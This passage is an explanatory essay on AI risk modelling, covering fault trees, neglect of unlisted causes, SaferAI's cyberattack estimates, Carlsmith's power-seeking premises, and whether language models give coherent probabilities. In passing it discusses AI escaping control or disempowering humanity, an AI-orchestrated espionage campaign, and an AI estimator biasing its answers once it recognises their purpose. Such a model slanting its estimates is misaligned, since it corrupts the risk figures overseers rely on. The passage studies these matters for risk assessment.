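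SaferAI's method has a third gate, called CHOICE, for alternatives that rule each other out. An intruder might smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. Leaving an option out of this gate makes the estimate too low if the missing option works better than the listed ones, and too high if it works worse but attackers would often choose it.

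### What SaferAI's method leaves out

Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, calculate the yearly damage from a scenario by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, 20 criminal groups that each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $5 million in damage per success, would cause $20 million in damage a year. Experts estimate these quantities first for attacks without AI, then for attacks that use AI systems able to solve increasingly hard test problems.

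Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero in both their OR and AND gates. A leak in the success probability would cover unlisted ways for those 20 groups to get in, but not attackers missing from the count, such as an AI agent acting on its own. A complete model would need one leak inside each scenario and another for scenarios that nobody modeled.

Murray and colleagues recognize a version of this problem, writing that splitting a step into specific ways of doing it "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the model splits this step into fake emails and software flaws, the expert's estimates will leave out break-ins that rely on a bribed employee. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when splitting it would add more error than it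 removed.

Support theory suggests that splitting a step into parts could also cause the opposite error, making its estimate too high even when the bribed employee is missing, just as splitting a branch of the car tree raised its share. It is hard to know which error is larger without asking one group of experts about the whole step and another about its parts.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasoning for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, although there was only one reviewer. A path missing from the model is probably harder to spot than a wrong number. In the 1978 car experiment, people judged a fault tree with large sections removed to be about as complete as the full one. SaferAI could repeat its test with a path deleted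 instead of a number changed.

### New kinds of attack over 12 months

SaferAI's developers chose their scenarios partly by looking at which attacks had been common, and they acknowledge that this favors familiar ones. Experts had suggested more unusual scenarios, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI worms (self-spreading programs). Murray and colleagues argue that the bias may be justified for the next 12 months because novel scenarios are likely "a fairly small part of the risk universe".

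Criminals have little reason to abandon methods that work, so most of next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's. This supports the argument if "part of the risk" means the number of attacks, but the argument is weaker if it means damage. Suppose ordinary attacks will cost $20 billion next year, and a novel attack has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The novel attack adds $5 billion to the expected cost, which is a fifth of the new $25 billion total.

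The novel attack matters even more to a regulator who wants to know the chance of a single attack that costs over $100 billion. If ordinary attacks have a 0.5% chance of doing that, the novel one accounts for about two-thirds of the total chance. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modeling such events separately. That separate model would need its own allowance for novel attacks.

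The 12-month limit also conflicts with Murray and colleagues' aim of making their models more "future-proof". They link scores on AI tests to levels of risk so that analysts can update an estimate when a better AI system comes out. These updates change the probabilities of the listed scenarios but don't add new ones. If new kinds of attack make up 5% of the risk after one year, and the old list loses another 5% of its remaining coverage each year, the list omits 14% of the risk after three years and 23% after five.

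A historical record of attacks can go out of date within a year. Murray and colleagues published their method in December 2025 and cite a report that Anthropic, an AI company, had published the month before on the "first reported" espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. A modeler looking for precedents a year earlier would not have found that campaign. However, a single campaign doesn't show that novel attacks cause much of the damage.

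The argument that novel scenarios are a small part of the risk is weakest outside cybersecurity. SaferAI also wants to apply its method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. There is no record of AI systems escaping human control on a catastrophic scale, so every scenario in which they do is novel.

Biological weapons are a more hopeful case. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, which covers both listed and unlisted paths because an attack by any path would have ended the attack-free period. If a kind of attack hasn't happened in 30 years, and the risk was the same every year, that risk was probably below 10% a year (with 95% confidence). The limit is loose and applies to the years before AI could help much, but it lets a modeler check whether a proposed leak is far too large.

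Novel attacks are missing, and the developers also dropped many known combinations of attacker, target and method. They admit that the method doesn't yet give a "total risk" that a regulator could compare with a limit. To set a limit, an analyst would have to work out how each modeled scenario relates to the broader category it represents. If the analyst judged that a scenario accounted for a third of its category's risk, tripling the estimate would allow for the unmodeled scenarios, as a leak does.

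### Covering more hazards with rougher numbers

Modelers can also try to leave fewer hazards out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It favors covering a wide range of hazards over analyzing a few in depth, and prefers "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

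Their method starts with four broad aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialized knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of life it could affect. Assessors work down from these through more detailed levels to individual hazards. They imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm would become possible. For example, they might ask what an AI could do with its existing access if it planned much better. They also consider harm from dangerous capabilities and from poor performance on useful tasks.

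This procedure resembles the full car tree more than the pruned ones, because it makes assessors look in places they might have skipped. Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect it to find everything. They say the individual hazards they supply are only illustrations, and that assessors have to add their own. For unforeseen risks, they recommend "ample buffer" in the assessment, which serves the same purpose as a leak, but they don't specify how large the buffer should be.

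The numbers are rougher than SaferAI's because assessors put the likelihood of each hazard in a band that can cover a tenfold range, such as 1% to 10%. If correcting an omission raises the total from 21% to 29%, the total often stays in the same band. An increase of that proportion moves only about one in seven estimates into the next band, assuming they are spread evenly across a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. Coarse bands therefore make small omissions matter less, but they also make it harder to see how much a safety measure reduces risk.

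The hazard categories overlap on purpose, so that a danger is less likely to be missed. This is sensible for finding hazards, but adding up the probabilities would count some disasters more than once, as it would in the 2026 Delphi study. Murray and colleagues have a more practical objection, that the method produces a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion to the SaferAI method, that published examples of AI scenarios tend to cover one subject at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological threats. The fault tree that Barrett and Baum drew in 2016 had several catch-all branches, but it assigned no probabilities. SaferAI's models do assign them, but without a catch-all branch. No AI risk model published since 2016 appears to include a leak (the probability that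 an outcome results from causes the model doesn't list) above zero. The margins that NASA researchers derived from accident records could suggest a value, but they come from technologies that change much more slowly than AI.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts build several models with different assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists do. They say confidence should increase when the models agree. This reasoning works for errors that differ between models, but not for a failure path that all of them leave out. Five teams that start from the same well-known scenarios could agree closely on a total that is much too low.

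### One chain of premises or many routes

Some estimates of AI risk cover a single path to catastrophe. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises. The first three are roughly that people will be able to build very capable AI agents by 2070, that they will have strong reasons to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some of the dangerous agents will seek power in harmful ways, that this will permanently disempower all of humanity, and that this outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%, but later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

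Long chains of premises are sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, but at 71% each they multiply to about 13%. Someone who slightly underestimates the probability of every premise will therefore get a total that is far too low, even if no single number looks unreasonable.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument. He thinks disaster can happen in many ways, whereas survival requires many things to go right. In fault-tree terms, Carlsmith's chain is an AND gate with no leak, so the calculation treats the future as safe whenever one premise fails. Adding a 10% leak for all other routes to disaster would raise the total from 5% to about 14.5%.

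Carlsmith estimated only the risk from AI systems that seek power, so the chain can't be faulted for leaving out terrorists who use AI. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat 5% as the total risk from AI. But Soares's objection still applies to other ways that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, safe agents could be easy to build, and a reckless company could build dangerous ones anyway.

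However, a long list of routes can make the total too high. Suppose ten routes each have a true probability of 1%, for a total of about 10%. If people rate each one at 3% because it is vivid, the total becomes 26%. The doctors in Tel Aviv made the same kind of error with only four outcomes.

Routes also share premises. Suppose all ten require AI systems that nobody can control, which have a 30% chance of existing, and that each route then has an independent 20% chance of leading to disaster. The total is

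0.3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 27%.

Each of the ten routes has an overall probability of 6%, so a modeler who treats them as independent gets a 46% chance that at least one leads to disaster. The chance cannot exceed 30%, because no route can lead to disaster in the 70% of cases without such systems.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on which premises the routes share. A model should multiply by each shared premise once, then use an OR gate with a leak for the parts that differ. Almost every route to an AI takeover requires very capable AI, so that premise belongs in the chain. Some routes may not require safe agents to be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Carlsmith's low total is nearly right for the risk it covers if the routes share most of the premises, but Soares has the stronger case if they share few.

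### When the list contains ways to survive

An incomplete list can also make disaster look too likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways that could happen:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
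- Humanity bans AI research.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that want to do so.

"AI Survival Stories" uses its list of four ways humanity might survive AI to produce rough estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. For example, suppose each survival story has a 40% chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. The chance that all four fail is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

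Humanity might also survive in ways the four stories don't cover. A war or an economic collapse could stop AI research without a ban or a scientific barrier, and hostile AI systems might gain more from trading with people than from destroying them. If such unlisted ways together have a 20% chance of saving humanity after the four stories fail, P(doom) falls from 13% to about 10%. People who neglect unlisted survival stories the way they neglect unlisted car faults will be too pessimistic.

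But the calculation can also leave out disasters. Even if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a weaker system could still help someone create a deadly pathogen. If humanity has a 3% chance of being destroyed this way when one of the survival stories comes true, P(doom) goes back up to 13%. The two omissions cancel out here, but there is no general reason to expect this. An analyst who adds a leak for unlisted disasters should also add one for unlisted ways to survive.

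### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, and few people know enough about both AI and the risk being modeled. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried having a language model make the estimates. They had it play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies, and averaged its answers.

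The results passed several checks. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that a hypothetical AI could solve, and the trend closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. When Murray and colleagues based the same estimate on two different tests of hacking skill, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But these checks only covered steps already in the model. The five imaginary experts all answer the same question about a listed step, so even a sensible average of their answers can't add a path that the model left out.

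Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the language model estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one that poses it. An AI that recognized the purpose of the questions might bias its answers.

For risk models, it also matters whether a language model's probabilities are consistent with each other. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on Jev, a TypeSafe system that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download. They used 160 items, each with three labels, and told the systems that exactly one label applied. For instance, the labels might be that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

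The researchers asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on average and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 items, much like those of the doctors in Tel Aviv. Qwen's added up to 71%. The table gives the average answers to three kinds of question. For Qwen, they either measured how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or asked it to write down a probability.

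| Statement | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, chance of starting with "yes" | Qwen, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is A | 33% | 38% | 24% | 34% |
| The label is not A | 67% | 67% | 50% | 71% |
| The label is B or C | 67% | 62% | 43% | not asked |

The 71% total comes from the "yes" measurement. It may not apply to SaferAI's method, which uses written estimates, because Qwen's written probabilities for the three labels would add up to about 103%. The written answers still had errors that don't show up in the averages. The sum of the probabilities for "A" and "not A" was off from 100% by an average of 12 percentage points.

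"The label is not A" is the closest thing in this test to a catch-all, because it covers the other labels without naming them. Jev gave it almost exactly the right probability on average, while Qwen's "yes" measurement was much too low. Naming the other labels lowered the probability for both systems, although support theory predicts that it will rise or stay the same. However, the instructions had already defined all three labels, so the catch-all contained nothing unknown.

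*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) comes closer to the pruning experiments because it merges options. It tests systems that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. When two or more options were merged into one, such as "upper left or bottom right", the smallest system gave the merged option 11.5 percentage points less, on average, than it had given the separate options in total. In one case, it gave "upper left" 98% but "upper left or bottom right" only 31%. The largest system's average shortfall was 5.4 points.

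Noh and colleagues found that the average of the separate options' probabilities predicted the combined option's probability better than their sum did. If a language model treated a catch-all category the same way, it would give the category about as much probability as one typical cause inside it, no matter how many causes the category covered. Ten unlisted causes with a 3% probability each would together get 3% instead of 30%. This is speculative, because a catch-all doesn't name its parts as a combined option does.

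Noh and colleagues reduced the average mismatch between the smallest system's answers from 14.8 to 5.8 percentage points by training it on questions that grouped the same options in different ways. Ordinary training on correct answers made the system more accurate but did not remove the shortfall.

How closely the probability for a broad category matches the total for its parts also varies by system. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared the probabilities that Jev and another system, Laya, gave to broad categories of question or request with the totals for the specific labels inside them. To make the two sets of answers agree, Jev would have had to move an average of 22% to 35% of its probability to a different category, depending on the data, and Laya 42% to 69%.

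Joy also tried estimating the broad category first and then the specific label within it. On one set of customer requests, this lowered Jev's accuracy by 23 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21. Modelers therefore can't assume that breaking a question into parts will improve a language model's estimates. The dataset also included requests that fit none of the categories, which could have tested a catch-all, but Joy excluded them because the method needed a complete list.

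More advanced models do better, at least on well-defined problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, then for the probabilities needed to calculate it in stages. In one type of problem, a machine had one of three faults, and the model had to judge from an inspection log which fault was likely. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models' inconsistencies persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

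Potash also found that, in all seven models, answers with larger inconsistencies tended to be further from the truth. A risk modeler could therefore use inconsistency to flag doubtful estimates without knowing the right answer. Consistency is weaker evidence that an estimate is accurate, because a model that omits a fourth fault can still give perfectly consistent estimates for the other three.

Probabilities that don't add up to 100% can be scaled so that they do. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that scaling improved one measure of error when a language model gave probabilities for three options that covered every possibility, but could not confirm that it made the answers more accurate. If the list is incomplete, scaling could seriously distort the estimates. For example, if a model gives three AI scenarios 30%, 20%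 and 10%, scaling turns them into 50%, 33% and 17%, and removes the 40% that may have belonged to everything else.

None of these five tests appears to have included a category for unlisted causes, so nobody knows whether language models neglect it as people do. Researchers could find out by giving a model full and pruned lists of causes in separate conversations and measuring how much more probability it assigns to "all other problems" when the list is pruned. They would need new topics, since a model may have read about the 1978 car experiment and learned the expected answer. The test should be cheap, since Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for all 3,360 of their requests to Jev.

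## Asking experts to list more causes before they give probabilities

Unlike a risk model with a fixed list of paths, experts can add causes before they estimate probabilities. If they neglect "other" because they can't think of what belongs there, a few minutes of listing causes should help. There is fairly good evidence that people forget unlisted causes, but weaker evidence that listing them corrects people's probabilities. In one experiment, the people who listed more causes assigned less probability to the catch-all category.

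Listing more causes can also make experts' probabilities add up to more than 100%. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts who work through many scenarios can end up raising most of the probabilities at once. Making people divide a fixed 100% among the scenarios solves this problem for some questions about AI risk but not for others.

### Managers with half the causes missing

In a 1988 experiment, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo tested hospitality managers on a fault tree. One branch had twelve causes, and the researchers removed six. *Managing Overconfidence*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Russo co-wrote, reports that very little of the missing causes' probability moved to the "all other" category, where it should have gone if the managers had kept all the major causes in mind.

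The 1978 car experiment left out whole main branches of the tree, whereas here the missing causes were inside a single branch. People can therefore underestimate missing causes even when a tree includes every main branch. An AI survey that lists "misuse" separately could have the same problem if it divided misuse into cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and "other misuse".

The article concludes that people forget causes that aren't listed. That is probably right, but the low figure for "other" doesn't prove it, because managers who remembered a missing cause might have counted it under one of the six that remained. Russo and Kolzow later found that forgetting and unclear categories both contribute to the error. Listing more causes helps with the forgetting but not with the unclear categories.

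Other research also points to forgetting. In *The Availability Explanation of Excessive Plausibility Assessments* (1981), Tom Mehle and colleagues argued that people overrate listed hypotheses because the others are hard to bring to mind. In later laboratory experiments, people who were distracted while learning about a set of possibilities gave higher probabilities afterward. The number of alternatives they came up with accounted for the whole effect.

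Support theory gives a rough estimate of the most that listing could help. Suppose "other" should get 40%, and people normally give unlisted causes a fraction w of their proper weight. Suppose also that an expert names some of the unlisted causes before estimating, and then gives those their full weight. The table shows the share "other" would get, using the values of w from the doctors and from the students who saw the tree with no ignition branch.

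| How much of the unlisted risk the expert names first | Doctors' discount, w = 0.45 | Students' discount, w = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 11% |
| Half | 33% | 28% |
| All | 40% | 40% |

Naming half of the unlisted risk recovers more than half of the lost points in both columns. But the calculation assumes that a cause gets its full weight as soon as someone thinks of it, and several experiments give reasons to doubt that.

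### Why a longer list can make "other" look smaller

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a study of fault trees and expertise, found that people who listed more examples of "all other problems" gave that category less probability, apparently because the longer task felt harder. This contradicts a simple version of the forgetting account, in which people underestimate the category because its label doesn't bring specific faults to mind the way "battery" does. If that were the whole explanation, listing more examples should have raised the probability.

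The experiment gives survey designers reason to ask for two or three causes rather than ten. It doesn't show whether a short list is better than none, because it compared only two amounts of listing. The right number probably also depends on the person. The difficulty of the task swayed mainly people who knew little about the subject, so a longer list should do specialists less harm.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* describes a tendency to give each category an equal share of the probability, which also limits how much listing causes can help. An expert who can name twenty causes that are not on the form may still start from an equal share for "other" and adjust too little, because the form has only one line for all twenty.

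In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, a review for analysts, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) treat the omission of important variables and the effect of pruning a fault tree as separate problems, both difficult to correct. They attribute the first to automatic mental associations, and recommend asking for alternatives, asking for extreme or unusual scenarios, and working in groups. They attribute the second to the way people turn an impression into a number, and recommend changing how people give the numbers, for example by asking how many times more likely one branch is than another. If they are right, a survey that just asks for more causes addresses only the first problem.

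### Warnings, open questions, examples and pooled lists

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence warning people that the list is incomplete. The students in the 1978 car experiment read such a warning in their instructions and still gave "all other problems" far too low a probability. The warning may have helped, since there was no unwarned group to compare them with, but it clearly wasn't enough.

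Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, writing for business executives, are pessimistic about warnings in general because, in their experience, knowing about biases has done little to improve business decisions. Their judgment comes from practice and covers many biases, but it fits the car results. People who are warned learn that something is missing, but not what it is or how much it matters. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest giving people statistics to counter their reliance on whatever is easy to recall. A mechanic could be given the percentage of breakdowns that came from causes not on the chart, but no such percentage exists for AI catastrophes.

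A second option is to ask experts an open question about possible causes before they see any list. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that showing people some members of a category can make it harder for them to recall the others. Someone who has just read "loss of control", "misuse" and "war" may keep returning to those three. But an open question only produces ideas, so a researcher would still have to check whether experts who answered it gave "other" more probability than experts who didn't.

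The third option is to write examples into the catch-all's label. In the experiments on business schools and on untypical examples, this left the estimates unchanged or lowered them. This conflicts slightly with the advice to ask for extreme or unusual scenarios. That advice makes sense while people are searching for causes, but putting the unusual scenarios in the label they have to judge may lower their estimates.

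The last option is to pool lists from several people. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a version that uses language models to find the causes of software faults in heavy vehicles. Agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, so the system splits the work among several agents in separate sessions. One builds a timeline and a fault tree, tracing each link in the code. Another searches more freely for causes the tree might miss, and a third concentrates on the implementation. The system then merges their hypotheses and ranks a mechanism higher when agents that worked differently arrive at it.

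Agreement among analysts is useful evidence when a fault has already happened and they can check the code. It is weaker evidence in a survey about AI catastrophes, where twenty researchers might all name engineered pathogens only because they have read the same reports.

The overlap between lists can be useful in another way, because it gives a rough estimate of how many causes everyone has missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one expert names 12 causes, another names 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second expert found 6 of the first expert's 12, or half, so the 10 causes on the second list are probably about half of all the causes there are to find:

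12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two lists together contain 16 different causes, so the estimated total is 20 and about 4 are missing from both. If the experts have read the same papers, though, their lists will overlap too much. With 8 causes in common, the estimated total falls to 15, the combined list has 14, and it would seem that only one cause is missing. Experts from different fields would give a more accurate estimate. The method still estimates only the number of missing causes, not their probabilities, so four missing causes could account for almost none of the risk or most of it.

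| Method | What researchers have measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the list is incomplete | Probabilities, but with no group that went without the warning | "Other" was still far too low |
| Producing reasons for "other" | Probabilities | People who produced more reasons gave "other" less |
| Researcher's examples inside the label | Probabilities | No rise, or a fall when the examples were untypical |
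| Separate lists, then pooled | Hypotheses about software faults | A wider search, with no probability for a catch-all |

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

Organizations often look for causes of failure with a "premortem", which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A team imagines that its project has failed, and each member writes down reasons for the failure before anyone discusses them. Because everyone has agreed to assume the failure, people who would feel disloyal predicting it can explain it.

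A case in *Managing Overconfidence* shows how listing more causes could help. The marketing staff of a leading American manufacturer expected to sell between 23 and 35 units a day, so the company built a highly automated factory suited to that range. A worldwide recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the plant lost a great deal of money. If someone had asked the staff beforehand to imagine the factory half idle three years later and explain why, a recession would probably have been among their first answers.

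Klein drew on *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington studied "prospective hindsight", or explaining a future event as though it had already occurred. Certainty mattered more than tense, since people wrote longer explanations for an event they were told to treat as certain, whether it lay in the past or the future. Klein credits the technique with making people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the experiments measured the explanations people wrote, and having more reasons for a failure doesn't necessarily improve an estimate of its probability.

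The 2020 survey of AI researchers already had part of this design, because it told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe had occurred. Unlike a premortem, it showed them five scenarios along with this assumption. Another survey could keep the assumption and ask people to write down how the catastrophe happened before they see anyone else's list.

A premortem is riskier when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen at all. Explaining how an event could happen tends to make it seem more likely, and the team spends its time on failures without considering how things could go right. Its estimate of the total probability of catastrophe may rise for these reasons alone.

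### When scenarios push the total above 100%

The main evidence for this objection comes from Tetlock's work on political experts. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that experts in his long-running forecasting study rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. For example, they might judge whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. In separate experiments, Tetlock had experts think through scenarios that led to different futures. As they added detail to the scenarios, many of the probabilities rose together, and the total passed 100%.

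Support theory would predict this. A detailed story about Quebec either leaving Canada or staying makes that outcome easier to believe. Unless people compare the two outcomes, they can raise their estimate of one without lowering their estimate of the other.

The experts whom survey designers would most want may also be the most at risk. CXO Advisory says in its summary of Tetlock's book that the best forecasters were open-minded, self-critical people who appreciated complexity, but that open-mindedness could make them susceptible to this kind of confusion. Someone who takes every scenario seriously will probably list causes well and then struggle to call any of them unlikely.

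Forcing the answers to total 100% removes the contradiction but doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities. Suppose an expert first assigns 30% to loss of control, 20% to misuse, 15% to war and 35% to "other". The expert then works through scenarios and gives new answers, which a researcher scales to total 100%.

| | First answers | Scenarios for every category | After scaling | Scenarios for "other" only | After scaling |
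|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 30% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Misuse | 20% | 35% | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| War | 15% | 25% | 17% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Other | 35% | 45% | 30% | 55% | 46% |

"Other" ends up at 30% or 46% depending on which categories the expert spent time on, although the expert has learned nothing new about any of them. If "other" started too low because people had neglected it, the extra attention may correct the error or overcorrect it. The probabilities add up to the same fixed total either way, so the total doesn't show which happened. The same would happen if the expert, rather than a researcher, adjusted the probabilities.

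A fixed total answers Tetlock's objection well when the categories don't overlap, one of them is a catch-all, and the aim is to divide probability among the possible causes of a catastrophe that everyone has agreed to assume. Without a catch-all, the fixed total would force experts to assign all the probability to the named scenarios.

Scaling probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't work for risks that can happen together, like the 24 in the 2025 Delphi study of AI experts, because the probabilities of such risks don't have to add up to 100%. It also does little to correct the overall chance of catastrophe, because "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" always add up to 100%, even when an expert has listed thirty ways for AI to go wrong and none for it to go right. The remedy in that case is to ask experts to list ways for AI to go right as well as ways for it to go wrong.

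Another safeguard is to have experts argue against each scenario they propose. The language-model analysts in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* must enter at least one piece of evidence against every explanation, or state that they looked and found none. A survey could ask for the same thing in a sentence. This would slow respondents down, but a scenario that still seems plausible after its author has argued against it probably deserves more weight than one that is just a good story.

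Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence that people can learn to list more possibilities while keeping the total probability at 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes scenario training that took forecasters less than an hour a year. It taught them to identify what was driving events, question their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Collins says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training a rare exception. But the training combined several lessons, so its success can't be credited specifically to listing more futures. The tournament's questions also had outcomes that anyone could list in advance.

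### What an open round could recover in an AI survey

A survey of AI experts could use the open question as a first round. Respondents would assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and, working alone, write down two or three ways it might have happened. The researchers would merge the answers, define each category, and send the list back with a line for "anything else". In the second round, respondents would divide 100% among the lines.

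Asking for more causes first should work well for causes that some experts know but the survey's designers left out. If the 2020 survey had begun with a round for listing causes, all 75 respondents could have judged the ideas that some of them put in comments, such as fragile automated infrastructure. The 2025 Delphi study could have done this even more easily, because its experts already answered in three rounds. It would have needed only one more question and a rule for adding risks to the list.

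But adding lines to the list would also change the answers for reasons unrelated to what the experts believe. If respondents tend to divide probability equally among the lines, a longer list gives "other" a smaller starting share, and each new scenario may get more probability than it would have contributed to "other". The researchers could limit this effect by giving separate lines only to scenarios that several people had named independently. They could also ask half of the respondents to use the shorter list, to see how much of the change came from the new ideas and how much from the new lines.

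The open round can't reveal causes that none of the respondents has imagined. A driver in 1978 could have listed faults for hours without thinking of electronic keys. Pooling the lists of a thousand drivers would still have left out electronic keys, and comparing the overlap between those lists would have suggested that almost nothing was missing. That comparison estimates how many causes people like the respondents could name, not how many exist.

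If experts list most of the causes they know of in the first round, the "other" category becomes smaller and harder to judge. Before that round, it contains both known scenarios and surprises, so an expert can estimate part of it by thinking of examples. Afterward, the known scenarios are listed separately and "other" consists mostly of surprises. An expert who tries to think of an example will find none, and may take that as a reason to give "other" a probability of only 2%.

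To judge how likely the causes still missing from their list are, experts need to consider the history of such lists. They could ask how many of today's prominent scenarios were missing from lists made five years ago, and how much probability people now give to those scenarios, as in the comparison of the 2020 survey with an imagined list from 2015.

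## Checking a breakdown and correcting it after the answers are in

Experts who have listed every cause they can think of may still assign the wrong probability to "other", so some researchers correct the answers as well as refining the questions. They compare the answers people give when shown different lists, estimate how much the lists affected those answers, and calculate what people would have reported without that effect.

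In a coin-tossing experiment, beliefs recovered this way fitted people's answers to other lists better than the true probabilities did. But these corrections can only recover beliefs people already hold, so they can't account for causes that people have never thought of. The Good–Turing estimate gives a probability for kinds of event that nobody has seen, but it works only if future events come from the same source as past ones, which is a poor assumption for AI catastrophes.

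### Giving different groups different lists

To check a breakdown, researchers can give randomly chosen groups lists of different lengths. They then add up the probabilities each group gave to everything outside a core of scenarios that appears on every list. This total should be the same for every group, because it covers the same possibilities. Here is an invented example with loss of control and misuse as the core.

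| | Three-line list | Four-line list | Six-line list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Misuse | 32% | 27% | 22% |
| Everything else ("other" plus any extra lines) | 28% | 38% | 48% |

The totals for everything else differ by up to 20 points, so this breakdown fails the check. It's harder to say which total is closest to what the experts believe. If they neglect unlisted causes, the six-line list gives the best total of the three, but even its 48% is too low because that list has its own "other" line. If they are drawn toward equal shares, all three totals are too high. A weight (λ) of 0.6 on equal shares and an underlying belief of 20% would produce exactly these totals. The average of the three, 38%, would be wrong in either case.

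The core scenarios don't help much to distinguish the two explanations. When the breakdown goes from three lines to six, a pull toward equal shares takes 10 points from each core scenario. If people discounted unlisted causes instead, both scenarios would shrink by the same proportion, to about 29% and 23%. Those figures are only a point away from the ones in the table, and no ordinary survey could detect the difference.

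A line that should get almost no probability, like a meteorite branch on the car tree, would better distinguish between the explanations. If experts give it 3% on a three-line list, λ can't be 0.6, because a λ of 0.6 would give every line at least 20%.

Experts may also divide a subject differently without prompting. A security researcher might sort AI catastrophes by attacker, and an economist by the institution that fails. In *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, Bordley (2009) warns that forcing everyone to use the same partition could make their probabilities less informative. He presents a way to combine probabilities from different partitions.

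The first step in comparing experts' probabilities for "other" is to check that the category covers the same scenarios for each expert. Suppose one expert lists loss of control and misuse and gives "other" 40%, while a second lists those two plus three more scenarios and gives "other" 10%. The average, 25%, isn't the probability of any one event. If the second expert gave the three extra scenarios a combined 25%, that expert's probability for everything except loss of control and misuse is 35%, close to the first expert's 40%.

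*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* presents a method for combining forecasts from people whose probabilities are inconsistent or who answer only some of the questions, and reports that it performed well against rival methods on real forecasts. Letting people skip questions is sensible when they know nothing about a subject, but it could bias the probability of a catch-all category upward, as it may have done in the 2020 survey of AI researchers.

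### Estimating the pull toward equal shares from two lists

If bias toward equal shares is the main problem, researchers can estimate λ and correct for it using two lists. Suppose one group of experts sees four lines (loss of control, misuse, war and "other"), and a second group sees ten because the researchers have split misuse into seven kinds. "Other" covers the same scenarios on both lists, but the first group gives it 28% and the second gives it 22%.

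As with the stock index answers, λ is the gap between the two answers divided by the gap between the equal shares:

28% − 22% = λ × (1/4 − 1/10), so λ = 6/15 = 0.4.

Putting λ back into the formula for the short list gives the belief:

(28% − 0.4 × 25%) / 0.6 = 30%.

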